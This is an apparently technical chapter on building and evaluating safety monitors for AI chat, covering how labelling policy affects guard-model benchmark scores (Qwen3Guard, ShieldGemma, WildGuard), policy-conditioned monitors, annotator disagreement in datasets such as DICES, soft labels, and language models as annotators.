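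Written rules suit a monitor that has to treat all users alike. When annotators disagree, either someone misapplied the guideline or the guideline has a gap, and the builder can fix either problem. Outsiders can also read the rules and object to them. However, somebody has to choose the policy, perhaps without consulting the people it affects, and no guideline covers every text.

For most monitors, the labels should follow a written policy. Opinions are more useful earlier, when a small survey of the people affected can help the developer decide on the policy. The worst choice is to give annotators a brief definition and take a majority vote, because the resulting labels neither follow one policy nor record a range of views. Röttger and colleagues argue that most earlier datasets left it unclear whether annotators should follow a policy or give their own opinions.

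### One model under two policies

Qwen3Guard labels each text as safe, unsafe, or "controversial" if its harmfulness depends on the context or the application. Strict mode counts controversial texts as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. The table shows the Qwen team's F1 scores on English prompts, as percentages, for the 8B model in each mode and for two other guard models.

| Benchmark | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | WildGuard 7B | ShieldGemma 9B |
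|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 70.8 | 69.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 82.1 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 89.4 | 70.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 80.7 | 72.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 99.5 | 83.7 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 60.6 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.9 | 54.2 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 | 85.8 | 70.4 |

Loose mode is 14 points better than strict mode on ToxicChat, the logged chatbot prompts, and strict mode is 15 points better on Aegis. Both modes use the same model and differ only in how they treat controversial texts. ToxicChat has a more permissive policy than Aegis.

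A difference in policy can look like a difference in skill. In an invented example, a test has 300 clearly unsafe prompts, 100 borderline ones and 600 clearly safe ones, and a monitor sorts all three groups perfectly. Its loose mode flags only the clearly unsafe prompts, while its strict mode also flags the borderline ones. If the gold labels count borderline prompts as safe, loose mode scores 100%, while strict mode flags 100 prompts too many, which gives a precision of 75% and an F1 of 86%. If the gold labels count borderline prompts as unsafe, strict mode scores 100%, while loose mode misses 100 prompts, which gives a recall of 75% and an F1 of 86%.

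The penalty is larger when unsafe prompts are rare. With 70 clearly unsafe prompts instead of 300, strict mode's F1 on the permissive test falls to 58%. Only about 7% of ToxicChat's prompts are toxic, so the gap there reflects the mix of prompts as well as the policy.

A model's ranking on a single benchmark can therefore depend on how closely its policy matches that benchmark's labels. WildGuard beats Qwen3Guard's strict mode on ToxicChat but loses to its loose mode by 12 points. An extreme case is the Qwen team's own set of politically sensitive Chinese prompts, which is built around the team's policy. Qwen3Guard's 8B model scored 88.6 on it in strict mode, while the seven other guard models scored between 6 and 48. Qwen3Guard's policy has a category for political sensitivity, and ShieldGemma's has no equivalent.

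The Qwen team reports an average of 90.0 for the 8B model on the English prompts, ahead of 87.0 for its closest rival, PolyGuard-Qwen. This figure uses whichever mode scored higher on each benchmark. In either mode alone, the model averages about 86, below PolyGuard-Qwen. Picking the mode after seeing the scores amounts to adjusting the policy to fit the answers, and the rivals in the table had no such choice.

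The two modes are still useful, because a developer knows which policy the service follows and can pick a mode using a small labelled sample. The Qwen team also trained a 4B version without the controversial label. It scored 71.1 on ToxicChat and 86.1 on Aegis, both between the strict and loose scores of the version with the label. With only two labels, the model's boundary was a compromise that suited neither dataset best. A fair comparison would report both modes, or set the mode and every competing model's threshold on examples kept out of the test.

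The choice of policy matters more for prompts than for responses. The 8B model's two modes differ by more than 12 points on three of the seven prompt benchmarks, but by at most 6.3 points on the seven English response benchmarks. The Qwen team's explanation is that some dataset builders let borderline prompts through because the model may answer them safely, while others prefer to block them at the start. Builders should therefore decide how to treat borderline prompts before annotators label any prompts.

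### How Qwen3Guard got its middle label

The Qwen team had few examples of controversial texts, so it used models to find more. It split the training data in half and trained two models on the first half, one with extra safe examples and the other with extra unsafe examples. Both models then labelled the second half, and the team marked a text as "controversial" if the models disagreed on it. The team then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

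The team's account of this step is contradictory. The team reports that doubling the safe examples made a model more permissive, but then calls the model trained with extra safe examples "Strict" and says it tends to predict "unsafe". The observation about doubling is almost certainly right, because it came from an experiment and fits the cross-entropy penalty, under which extra safe examples lower the scores of borderline texts. The team probably swapped the descriptions of the two models. The error should not affect which texts were labelled controversial, because that depends only on whether the models disagree. But anyone copying the method should give the strict model extra *unsafe* examples.

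"Controversial" in this dataset therefore means that a text's label changed with the training mix. The label is not based on disagreement between people or on a comparison of written policies. The benchmark results suggest that it captures some differences in policy, but it may also cover texts that are simply hard to classify.

The effect of the label also varies by language. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts, switching the 8B model from strict to loose mode lowered F1 by 17 points in English and 45 in Arabic. A developer who picks a mode using English examples should recheck it in every other language the service supports.

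### Does a narrow policy explain ShieldGemma's scores?

ShieldGemma trails WildGuard by 35 points on WildGuardTest and 38 on HarmBench but leads by 10 on OpenAI Moderation, a pattern that a narrow policy would produce. Its policy covers six types of harm: sexually explicit material, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, violence, and obscenity. The team generated training data for only the first four, and the policy has no category for fraud, privacy or copyright. The OpenAI dataset mostly covers sexual content, hate, harassment, violence and self-harm, which are close to ShieldGemma's categories.

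Kang and colleagues built test data from over 150 written policies in eight fields. ShieldGemma 9B had an F1 of 2% on finance and 3% on law, compared with 87% and 76% for WildGuard. It also scored only 36% to 43% on social media, where its policy should fit better, compared with WildGuard's 74% to 76%, so its narrow policy can't fully explain its low scores.

The threshold is another likely cause. For ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, the Qwen team's figures for ShieldGemma match those in *ShieldGemma*, which reports F1 at the best threshold for each test. HarmBench has no safe prompts, so the best threshold there would flag everything and score an F1 of 100. ShieldGemma's F1 was 60.6, which means it flagged about 43% of the prompts and the threshold was too high. A lower one might have closed part of the gap.

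Further training also removes most of ShieldGemma's disadvantage. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several guard models on the same data with the same list of harms. ShieldGemma 9B then had an F1 of 90.9% on test data from the same sources, compared with 91.3% for Qwen3Guard 8B. ShieldGemma's low scores therefore seem to come mainly from its policy, training data and threshold, and a developer with suitable labelled data could correct all three.

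### Relabelling everything under one list of harms

GuardZoo, the dataset Mo and colleagues used, was built to address the problem of conflicting policies. It combines 32,460 texts from nine existing datasets and relabels them all under 15 harm categories. Three language models from different companies labelled each text, and the label stood only if all three agreed on whether the text was unsafe and on the categories. They agreed on 20,133 texts, and human annotators settled the other 12,327 (38%). The models therefore often disagreed even when they used the same list of categories.

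Training on the new labels raised F1 on texts from the same sources, from 70% to 90% for Llama Guard 3 and from 80% to 91% for Qwen3Guard 8B. Mo and colleagues then tested the fine-tuned models on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, which they had relabelled in the same way but kept out of training. The four ordinary guard models they tested on these datasets scored between 37% and 66%.

The mix of texts also changed between the training and held-out sources, so these drops do not prove that relabelling fails on new sources. The published totals and scores imply that about 59% of the texts from the training sources are unsafe, compared with roughly 18% of the held-out texts. That change alone would lower a monitor's F1 from about 91% to 65%, even if its recall and false positive rate stayed the same. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma both scored 66% on the held-out texts, so their lower F1 does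 not show that they handled those texts worse overall.

Qwen3Guard 8B did get worse. Its F1 of 37% and accuracy of 81% imply that it caught only about 30% of the unsafe held-out texts. Relabelling had removed the difference in policy, so it probably did worse because the texts themselves were unfamiliar. Mo and colleagues also tried sending each text to one of several specialised models, but their best version scored 66% as well.

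Relabelling is still worthwhile when a builder combines several datasets, because inconsistent labels would otherwise teach the monitor contradictory rules. But relabelling can't add kinds of text that the sources lack.

### Monitors that read the policy

A monitor could make relabelling unnecessary if it took the policy as part of its input and followed that policy. In compliance tests by Sadhu and colleagues, however, most guard models barely changed their verdicts when the rule changed. Newer experiments train monitors specifically to follow policies.

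Pham and colleagues tried this with text. They expanded their small guard model's training data with examples based on the training half of PolicyGuardBench, which pairs agent runs with written policies. The table shows the model's F1 score, as a percentage, on three tests.

| Test | Without policy examples | With policy examples |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuardBench (agent runs with policies like those in training) | 64.78 | 70.26 |
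| DynaBench (conversations with other policies) | 74.93 | 75.32 |
| ATBench (agent runs without a supplied policy) | 66.40 | 66.54 |

The gain was 5.5 points on policies like those in training and at most 0.4 points elsewhere, which could be noise. The model learned about a particular family of policies from the examples but became little better at following new ones. However, all the added policies came from PolicyGuardBench, and a more varied set might carry over better.

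The other two experiments concern images, so their results may not hold for text. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) built SafeEditBench from about 60 pairs of images, each made up of an unsafe image and an edited version without the unsafe part. Annotators labelled the same images under five policies, from one that allows everything to one that forbids even kissing. Piao and colleagues then fine-tuned a general model on one policy at a time. The table gives F1 as a percentage, except for the most permissive policy, where it gives accuracy because every image counts as safe.

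| Training | Policy 1 (most permissive) | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 (strictest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 47 | 21 | 37 | 71 | 70 |
| On policy 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On policy 4 | 63 | 15 | 41 | 74 | 58 |
| On policy 5 | 41 | 19 | 41 | 73 | 84 |

Piao and colleagues conclude that monitors trained on one policy can't generalise to others. The result for policy 1 is dramatic but unsurprising, because a model trained only on examples labelled "safe" will learn to give no other answer. The results for the other policies are less clear. Training on policy 5 raised the score on that policy by 14 points and lowered the score on policy 1 by 7, but changed the other three scores by less than 4. Training on policy 4 lowered the score on policy 5 by 12 points. With so few images, some of these differences may be due to chance.

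Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *PolicyShiftGuard*. Their benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, has 265 images and 2,000 combinations of an image with a set of policies. All but three of the images are acceptable under some policies and forbidden under others. Besides F1, the benchmark has a Policy Shift Score, which rewards a monitor only for getting the verdict right when the policy changes and the image stays the same. They trained their own model, also called PolicyShiftGuard, on pairs in which one policy allows an image and another forbids it, and held 12 of the 28 policies out of its training. Both scores in the table are percentages.

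| Model | F1, training policies | Policy Shift Score, training policies | F1, held-out policies | Policy Shift Score, held-out policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 66 | 2 | 56 | 3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 29 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67 | 45 | 74 | 56 |
| PolicyShiftGuard 7B | 87 | 74 | 67 | 70 |

F1 is a poor test of whether a monitor follows its policy. Qwen2.5-VL reached an F1 of 66% by flagging nearly every image, but its accuracy on the same images was 50%. Its Policy Shift Score was 2%, which means it almost never adjusted its verdict to the policy.

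Training on matched pairs of policies helped. PolicyShiftGuard kept a Policy Shift Score of 70% on the held-out policies, although its F1 fell by 20 points. Gemini 3 Flash, a general model without this training, had a higher F1 on those policies. PolicyShiftGuard led on the other 16 policies, partly because it was the only model that had trained on them.

For now, a developer who plans to change policies is better off with a monitor that takes the policy as input, though it may not follow a new one. The developer can test this by taking 100 texts near the boundary, writing two policies that require opposite verdicts on them, and counting how many the monitor labels correctly under both.

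### Labels that can survive a change of policy

Developers revise their policies, and each revision can make some of a dataset's labels wrong. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually don't record which guideline they applied to a text. If each label comes with a rule number, the dataset's builder can find every text that a revised rule affects. Whenever the policy gains a new rule, the builder must also search separately through the texts that annotators marked safe because no rule applied.

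Song and colleagues went further and separated the facts about each image from the verdict. Three models recorded the facts, such as whether the image showed a real weapon or had a medical context, and a majority vote settled the few disagreements. A program then applied each policy's rules to those facts to reach a verdict. When a policy changes, the builder can rerun the program without having the images labelled again.

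The same approach could work for text. Annotators might record whether the user asks for instructions, whether the setting is fictional, whether the text names a real person, and whether the assistant refused. Some facts will still need judgement, such as whether instructions are detailed enough to use. People should also check a sample of the resulting verdicts. In Song and colleagues' study, people who judged the images without seeing the labels gave matching answers 88% to 90% of the time.

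A builder can also measure how much an outside benchmark's policy differs from the deployment's. Annotators relabel 200 of the benchmark's texts under the deployment's guideline, without seeing the original labels. If 30 labels change, a monitor that followed the deployment's policy perfectly would get 85% accuracy on the original labels of that sample. Another monitor that scores 90% on the same labels may just have a policy closer to the benchmark's.

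## Handling disagreement among annotators

Annotators who follow the same written rules still disagree about some texts. Most training methods need one label per text, so dataset builders combine the annotators' votes, usually by majority. If only a minority of annotators recognises a harm, the majority vote labels the text safe, and the monitor learns to let similar texts through.

### Measuring agreement

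The simplest measure of agreement is the share of texts to which two annotators give the same label, but luck alone can make this share high. Suppose two annotators ignore the texts and each mark a random 5% as unsafe. They both choose "safe" for 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the texts and both choose "unsafe" for 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5% without having read anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

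κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each annotator uses each label. The two careless annotators get a kappa of 0, while perfect agreement gives 1.

Kappa compares two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of them, even if some skipped some of the texts. It starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

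### DICES

Most safety datasets have three to five annotators per text, which is too few to show whether a split vote reflects a real division of opinion. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) has far more for each of its conversations, in which people tried to provoke a Google chatbot into an unsafe reply. In one part, 123 people in the United States labelled all 350 conversations. In the other, 60 to 70 people from the United States and India labelled each of 990 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues later excluded 19 of the 123 annotators because their work looked careless, for instance when they gave every conversation the same label.

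The annotators judged the chatbot's last reply by answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A single "yes" made the overall rating unsafe, so accidental unsafe ratings are fairly likely. If an annotator has an independent 2% chance of mistakenly answering "yes" to each question, a safe reply has a 1 − 0.98¹⁶ = 28% chance of being rated unsafe. Even so, just over 60% of the ratings for the 350 conversations were safe, 33% were unsafe and the rest were unsure.

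An in-house safety expert also labelled the 350 conversations, and five other experts checked the labels. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. Only the expert said unsafe on 30% of all conversations, and only the crowd did on 4%. The sampling aimed for an even split of safe and unsafe conversations. If the expert called exactly half of them unsafe, the expert and the crowd agreed that 20% were unsafe and 46% were safe.

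| | Crowd: unsafe | Crowd: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: unsafe | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Expert: safe | 4 | 46 | 50 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The observed agreement is 66%. The chance agreement is 0.50 × 0.24 + 0.50 × 0.76 = 50%, so kappa is (0.66 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.32. The expert and the crowd agree only a little more often than they would by chance.

The crowd annotators also disagree with one another. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) reports an alpha of 0.24 for the 350 conversations. This means that two annotators' ratings of the same conversation differ about three quarters as much as two ratings picked at random from the whole dataset.

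### How the choice of panel changes a label

In one conversation from the DICES dataset, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully answers that it will be there when the user returns. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 61 of the 104 annotators rated the reply unsafe, 35 rated it safe and the rest were unsure. Among the 25 White annotators, 36% rated it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black annotators.

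An ordinary project would have asked about three people. If each has a probability *p* of saying unsafe, the probability that at least two of them do is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

A panel drawn entirely from the first group (*p* = 0.36) has a 30% chance of marking the reply unsafe, so it would probably let the reply pass. The chance rises to 78% for a panel drawn entirely from the second group (*p* = 0.70) and is 63% for a panel drawn from all 104 annotators.

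The formula assumes that the three people are random members of their group and judge independently. The groups are also small, so the exact 95% interval for the first group's rate is wide, from 18% to 57%, which puts the panel's chance of an unsafe label between 9% and 61%. For the second group, that chance is between 46% and 95%. Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, so a typical conversation probably divides the groups less.

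Adding annotators from the same group moves the two panels further apart. With 11 annotators instead of three, the chance that a majority votes unsafe falls to 17% for the first group and rises to 92% for the second. A larger panel makes the label more repeatable, but the label still reflects the view of whichever group the builder recruited.

### Why annotators disagree

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three causes of disagreement among annotators, each with its own remedy. They found examples of all three in the DICES dataset.

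| Cause | Example from DICES | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators misapply the task | Some marked a conversation unsafe because the user was offensive, although they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply | Clearer instructions, training and quality control |
| The policy is unclear | Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic | Add a rule for such cases |
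| Values differ | Millennials objected more than older annotators when the chatbot kindly steered a flat-earth believer to another subject | Decide openly whose view the policy should follow |

Majority voting treats disagreement the same way whether it comes from a careless mistake, an unclear policy or a conflict of values. It may correct the mistake, but it doesn't clarify the policy, and it settles the conflict in favor of whichever view more annotators hold.

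To find the causes of disagreement, Oesterling and colleagues built a simple model of each annotator, called an annotator policy model, from that person's past labels. They start with a list of concepts that might matter for safety, such as "ammunition" or "the model asks a follow-up question". A language model or a text-similarity program records which concepts occur in each text, without judging whether they are harmful. A second program looks for a short set of rules that reproduces one annotator's labels, for example "unsafe if the text mentions a false claim *and* the model changes the subject". A text counts as safe unless a rule applies. Because all the models use the same concepts, researchers can list the rules that one annotator seems to follow and another does not.

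The team first tested the method on annotators whose differences they knew. They told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the two models differed in the expected rules. The method was less exact on ordinary labels from five language models. Its rule-based version predicted 71% to 83% of the labels correctly but recovered only 47% to 78% of the texts that a language model had marked unsafe. The rules are therefore useful for finding patterns, but they miss too many unsafe texts to replace the annotator.

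The group findings in DICES need extra caution because a rule may rest on only one or two of the 350 conversations. For instance, one rule that set college-educated annotators apart came from a reply that suggested tea for a cough. Oesterling and colleagues also note that the method shows what annotators disagree about but not why.

An unclear policy is often hard to distinguish from a conflict of values, since any clarification favours somebody's view. A builder can still roughly separate the causes of disagreement by asking for new labels in stages. Annotators who disagreed first relabel the texts after a reminder of what to judge. They then relabel the texts still in dispute under a clarified rule. If they still disagree but can explain the rule correctly, the dispute is probably about values.

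Quality control can remove sincere minority views. Homan and colleagues looked for unreliable annotators partly by how often they disagreed with others, but checked each person's answers before excluding anyone. Safer signs of carelessness include implausibly fast work, identical answers throughout, or wrong answers to a few unambiguous test items.

Disagreement can also show the builder where to revise the guidelines. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a method in which several language models label each text and a program scores their disagreement from 0, if all agree, to 1, if every model chooses a different label. Averaging these scores for each label shows which definitions produce the most disagreement, so experts can spend more time on those.

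### Harm to oneself and harm to others

Some disagreement arises because "Is this harmful?" may mean harmful to the annotator or to somebody else. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) had 637 annotators each review about 50 of 1,000 images made from adversarial prompts. The annotators rated from 0 to 4 how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it.

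Every group gave higher scores for harm to others than for harm to oneself, and the groups differed less on harm to others. The average score for harm to oneself ranged from 0.70 among White annotators to 1.09 among Black annotators, a gap of 0.39. For harm to others, group averages ranged from 1.04 to 1.24, a gap of 0.20. Women's average was 0.21 above men's for harm to oneself and 0.08 above it for harm to others.

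The paper says that annotators were more consistent about harm to themselves, but its agreement score is lower for harm to oneself (0.57) than for harm to others (0.66). The scores fit the narrower gaps between groups, so the statement is probably a mistake.

The annotators' comments show that some of them misapplied the task, as in DICES. Although the instructions put the image first, some people judged the prompt, and others counted a distorted face as harmful when the image generator had only drawn it badly. A labelling form for a monitor should therefore ask whether the text breaks a named rule. If the builder also wants opinions, asking separately about the annotator and about other people will make the answers easier to interpret.

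### What to do with the votes

The table compares five ways to turn votes into training labels. The last column depends on whose standard is used, because a text that one group considers a false alarm may be a real harm to another.

| Method | Harms that gain | Harms that lose | Effect on false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Those that most annotators recognise | Those that only a minority recognises, such as an allusion to lynching | Fewest by the majority's standard |
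| Expert label | Those that the policy describes well | Those that the experts or their policy overlook | More, if the experts are stricter than users |
| Training on the spread of votes | Contested harms, if the threshold is low | Contested harms, if the threshold stays at 0.5 | Set by the threshold |
| Modelling groups or individuals | Harms to the groups that the developer gives weight | Harms to groups with little or no data | Set by the weights |
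| Flagging what any group finds unsafe | Almost all contested harms | None directly, though reviewers may miss severe cases among the extra flags | Most |

Researchers still use **majority vote** widely. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), for example, three language models judge each reply and the majority decides. In DICES, under the even split assumed above, the majority would flag only 20 of every 50 conversations the expert considered unsafe (40% recall), and 20 of every 24 conversations flagged would be unsafe according to the expert (83% precision). Oesterling and colleagues also compared the majority's rules with those of each demographic group. Most groups had rules that identified conversations they considered unsafe but the majority did not. The rules explained fewer of these disagreements for the largest groups, such as women and White annotators, who had more influence on the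 majority vote.

Experts who know the policy can catch breaches that a crowd misses, but which group is stricter depends on the material. In DICES the expert was much stricter than the crowd. For images, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) found in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* that a diverse pool of 630 people objected to many images that safety experts had passed. The gap was widest for bias and stereotypes, while the experts were often stricter about violent images. A monitor trained on those expert labels would catch more violence and less bias than one trained on the crowd's labels. Where experts and the crowd differ this consistently on one harm, the builder should check the policy for a gap before choosing either group's labels.

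The training target can be the share of annotators who said unsafe, often called a soft label, instead of 0 or 1. For the lynching conversation, that would be 61 out of 96, or 0.64, leaving out those who were unsure. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that this share is the correct target whenever people disagree systematically, and that using it improves calibration and reduces overfitting.

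With the training method described earlier, soft labels change an ideal monitor's scores but not which texts it flags at a threshold of 0.5. If one annotator in ten considers a kind of text unsafe, and a new panel of three labels each example, training on vote shares leads to an ideal score of 0.10. Training on majority votes leads to 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ ≈ 0.03, and with panels of 11 the score is below 0.001. Majority voting therefore pushes the score for a minority's concerns towards zero, especially with larger panels. The flagged texts are the same because both kinds of score cross 0.5 at the same point, where half of the annotators say unsafe.

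Experiments find little difference between training on majority labels and training on soft labels, which record how annotators' votes were split. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compares the two on HateXplain, a set of social media posts that annotators labelled hateful, offensive or normal. On posts where annotators disagreed between hateful and offensive, the model trained on soft labels scored 0.605 and the one trained on majority labels 0.595, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). About 70% of predictions on disputed posts still matched the majority. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), on sexism in Arabic comments, reports that soft labels had more effect on which comments the models got right than on how closely the models matched annotators overall. These models were also barely better than a word-counting classifier at identifying contested comments.

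Soft labels are still worth keeping if a developer intends to set a low threshold. A monitor's score also carries some information that is lost in a yes-or-no verdict. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated 150 mostly borderline prompts for harmfulness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the guard model WildGuard had an average error of 0.364 using its probabilities and 0.403 using its verdicts. Random guessing gave 0.386, so the verdicts were worse than guessing on these prompts.

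**Modelling groups or individuals.** A monitor can predict how each annotator or group would label a text, and the developer can choose how to weight those predictions after training, for instance by giving Black annotators more weight on texts about lynching. This approach needs many labels per person and may do worse in practice. On HateXplain, the version with a separate output for each annotator scored only 0.545 on disputed posts, but it averaged the outputs, and better weights might help.

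A model predicts an individual's ratings more accurately when it is given other ratings by the same person. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. The average error was 0.196, compared with 0.254 when the model received the group's average ratings. Personalizing predictions suits settings such as a filter for crude jokes, but not a monitor for weapons requests, because a user who wants help with a weapon would set a permissive standard.

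**Flagging what any group finds unsafe.** Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's rules. In their models, a rule can only mark a text as unsafe, so each addition can only increase the number of flags.

Parrish, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity-Aware Annotation for Conversational AI Safety*, counted a DICES conversation as unsafe if at least 10% of the annotators said so, which made 92% of the conversations count as unsafe. A monitor trained on such labels would flag almost everything in a similar set of provocative conversations.

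One study's main experiment simulated a cheaper way to find what a sensitive group would flag. All the annotators labelled 50 conversations to identify the demographic group that flagged each type of harm most often. For each of the remaining 300 conversations, at least three of five annotators came from the group most sensitive to that type of harm, and one "unsafe" vote was enough to flag the conversation. Recall rose from 79.5% with random panels to 83.0%, while precision fell slightly, from 96.5% to 96.3%.

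The high precision is not very informative here, because marking every conversation unsafe would already give about 92%. The published counts imply that the false positive rate, measured on the few conversations that counted as safe, rose from about 35% to 38%. Recall improved modestly, and the larger benefit is that the method needs 7,500 labels instead of 42,000.

A builder can combine annotators' votes differently for different harms. A single informed vote may be enough to send a possible child safety case to an expert, while a majority may be good enough for profanity. The dataset should keep every individual vote so that others can apply a different method.

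### How much demographics explain

Most of the evidence suggests that race, age and gender only weakly predict an annotator's label, although the lynching example might suggest otherwise. In the study by Li and colleagues, demographic and psychological traits together explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis allowed traits to combine. Features of the prompts explained 27%. The difference is large, even though the prompts varied widely in harmfulness by design, which limits the share that any trait could explain.

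In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) used toxicity labels from 5,002 people to test whether knowing annotators' demographic groups helps a model predict their labels. They started with a model that learned each annotator's habits and added a component for each demographic group. For comparison, they also assigned annotators to groups at random. For women, the average F1 was 62.2% without groups, 62.3% with the real groups and 62.4% with the random ones, and no difference for any group was statistically significant. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that an individual behaves like the average of their group.

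Their baseline model already had each person's labels for other comments as input, so the result shows only that demographics add little to those labels. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) similarly concludes that detailed demographic data may add little once a model has survey answers. Xu and colleagues found that a model built around demographic groups did better than its rivals on several datasets, including one on toxicity, but not on DICES, where demographics had little influence on the ratings.

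Groups of annotators can differ on average even when group membership predicts individual ratings poorly. Among the 48 White and Black annotators of the lynching conversation, guessing "unsafe" for everyone is right 52% of the time, and guessing by race is right 67% of the time. Guessing by race is still wrong for one person in three, even though this conversation was chosen because the groups differed so much.

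Combinations of annotators' demographic traits sometimes matter more than single traits. *GRASP* (2023) compares agreement within a group to agreement with outsiders, using an index where 1 means no difference. In the smaller part of DICES, the index was 1.07 for men, 1.14 for Latine annotators and 1.26 for White men.

Builders should recruit a varied pool of annotators, because groups left out of it can't register their objections. One member can't represent a whole group, so a builder who wants to know what people targeted by a certain harm think of it should ask several of them. Relevant experience may be a better basis for recruitment than demographics. Li and colleagues found that experience of online toxicity was among the strongest predictors of higher harm ratings, stronger than most demographic traits.

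### Disagreement as information and the need for one policy

People who want datasets to preserve disagreement argue that much of it is stable. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) randomly split the DICES annotators into two halves and calculated the share of each half that found each conversation unsafe. The correlation between the two sets of shares was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. If the votes were mostly careless noise, a conversation that divided one half would not reliably divide the other to a similar degree. A dataset builder who replaces a 60–40 split with a single label therefore loses information about the conversation.

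But a split can be stable even if one side has no good reason for its labels. If a fifth of annotators misunderstand the task and judge the user's words, about a fifth of each half will do so, and the split will be just as stable. The correlation rules out random error as the main explanation, but it does not distinguish misunderstandings from differences in values.

The main argument for enforcing one policy, as noted earlier, is that a monitor should treat all users alike. Some questions also have a correct answer however annotators vote, such as whether two medicines are dangerous together. Parrish and colleagues, who favour varied panels, accept that a platform may want to enforce one definition of safety and that experts' views matter more on medical misinformation.

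The two positions conflict less if the developer follows the earlier recommendation to ask for opinions while writing the policy, and then labels the texts according to that policy, even when most annotators disagree. The developer should also report recall separately on the texts that divided the annotators, because two monitors with the same overall recall may differ greatly on them.

A company may still hear the objections and ignore them, but if it publishes the individual votes alongside the policy, outsiders can at least see which objections it overruled.

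### Language models as annotators

Language models now do much of this labelling. They work quickly, spare people from reading disturbing texts, and can relabel a whole dataset whenever the policy changes, but using them doesn't remove disagreement. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label replies about drugs and weapons in BeaverTails, and every pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of them. The researchers infer that a new set of human annotators could change 3,000 to 6,000 of the dataset's labels, but this extrapolates from models to people. BeaverTails also provides no detailed guidelines for the models to follow, so clearer rules might have reduced the disagreement.

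A model can match the average opinion better than a typical person does. Movva and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels for the 350 DICES conversations with the share of people who found each one unsafe. The correlation was 0.59 for GPT-4 and 0.51 for the median annotator. However, the average of three random people did better than the model, with a correlation of 0.72. Newer models may close that gap.

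GPT-4's errors matter more than the average because they followed a pattern. Of the 27 conversations it labelled safe but most people found unsafe, 17 contained bland chatbot advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal matter. Of the 21 it labelled unsafe but most people found safe, 15 involved stereotypes or a neutral reply to a hateful remark. A monitor trained on GPT-4's labels would therefore have flagged less advice and more stereotyping than one trained on the crowd's labels. A pattern like this in one human annotator's labels affects only that person's share of the dataset, but it affects the whole dataset when a single model does all the labelling.

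Adding models helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three models are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases. If they all make the same errors, the majority is wrong in 10% of cases and every vote is unanimous. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) compares models with people on harmful election posts. It reports that majority votes generally agreed better with people when the models came from different families, and that five models did slightly worse than three.

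Disagreement between models is also a poor guide to disagreement between people. GPT-4 could not predict which DICES conversations White annotators and annotators of other races would rate differently. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites 2026 research in which the spread of models' labels only partly matched human disagreement. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, asking language models to estimate vote counts or imitate particular annotators did not reliably reproduce people's labels better than asking for a plain verdict. A builder who replaces a varied panel of people with several models therefore loses most of the evidence about who would object.

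People should still label a random sample from each harm category without seeing the models' answers, including texts on which all the models agree. The builder can then calculate kappa between people and models for each category, and check whether the models more often mislabel texts as "safe" or as "unsafe". If people review only the texts on which the models disagree, as happens in many projects, the models' shared mistakes stay in the dataset. Human labels matter most in the test set, because a monitor that has learned a model's mistakes will look accurate on a test set labelled by the same model.

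## Checking for overlap between training and test data

Once the examples are labelled, the builder divides them into a training set and a test set. The test should measure how the monitor handles texts it has not seen, so any overlap between the sets makes the monitor look better than it is. Overlap is common in neighbouring fields. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and judged that data leakage affected 57% of them.

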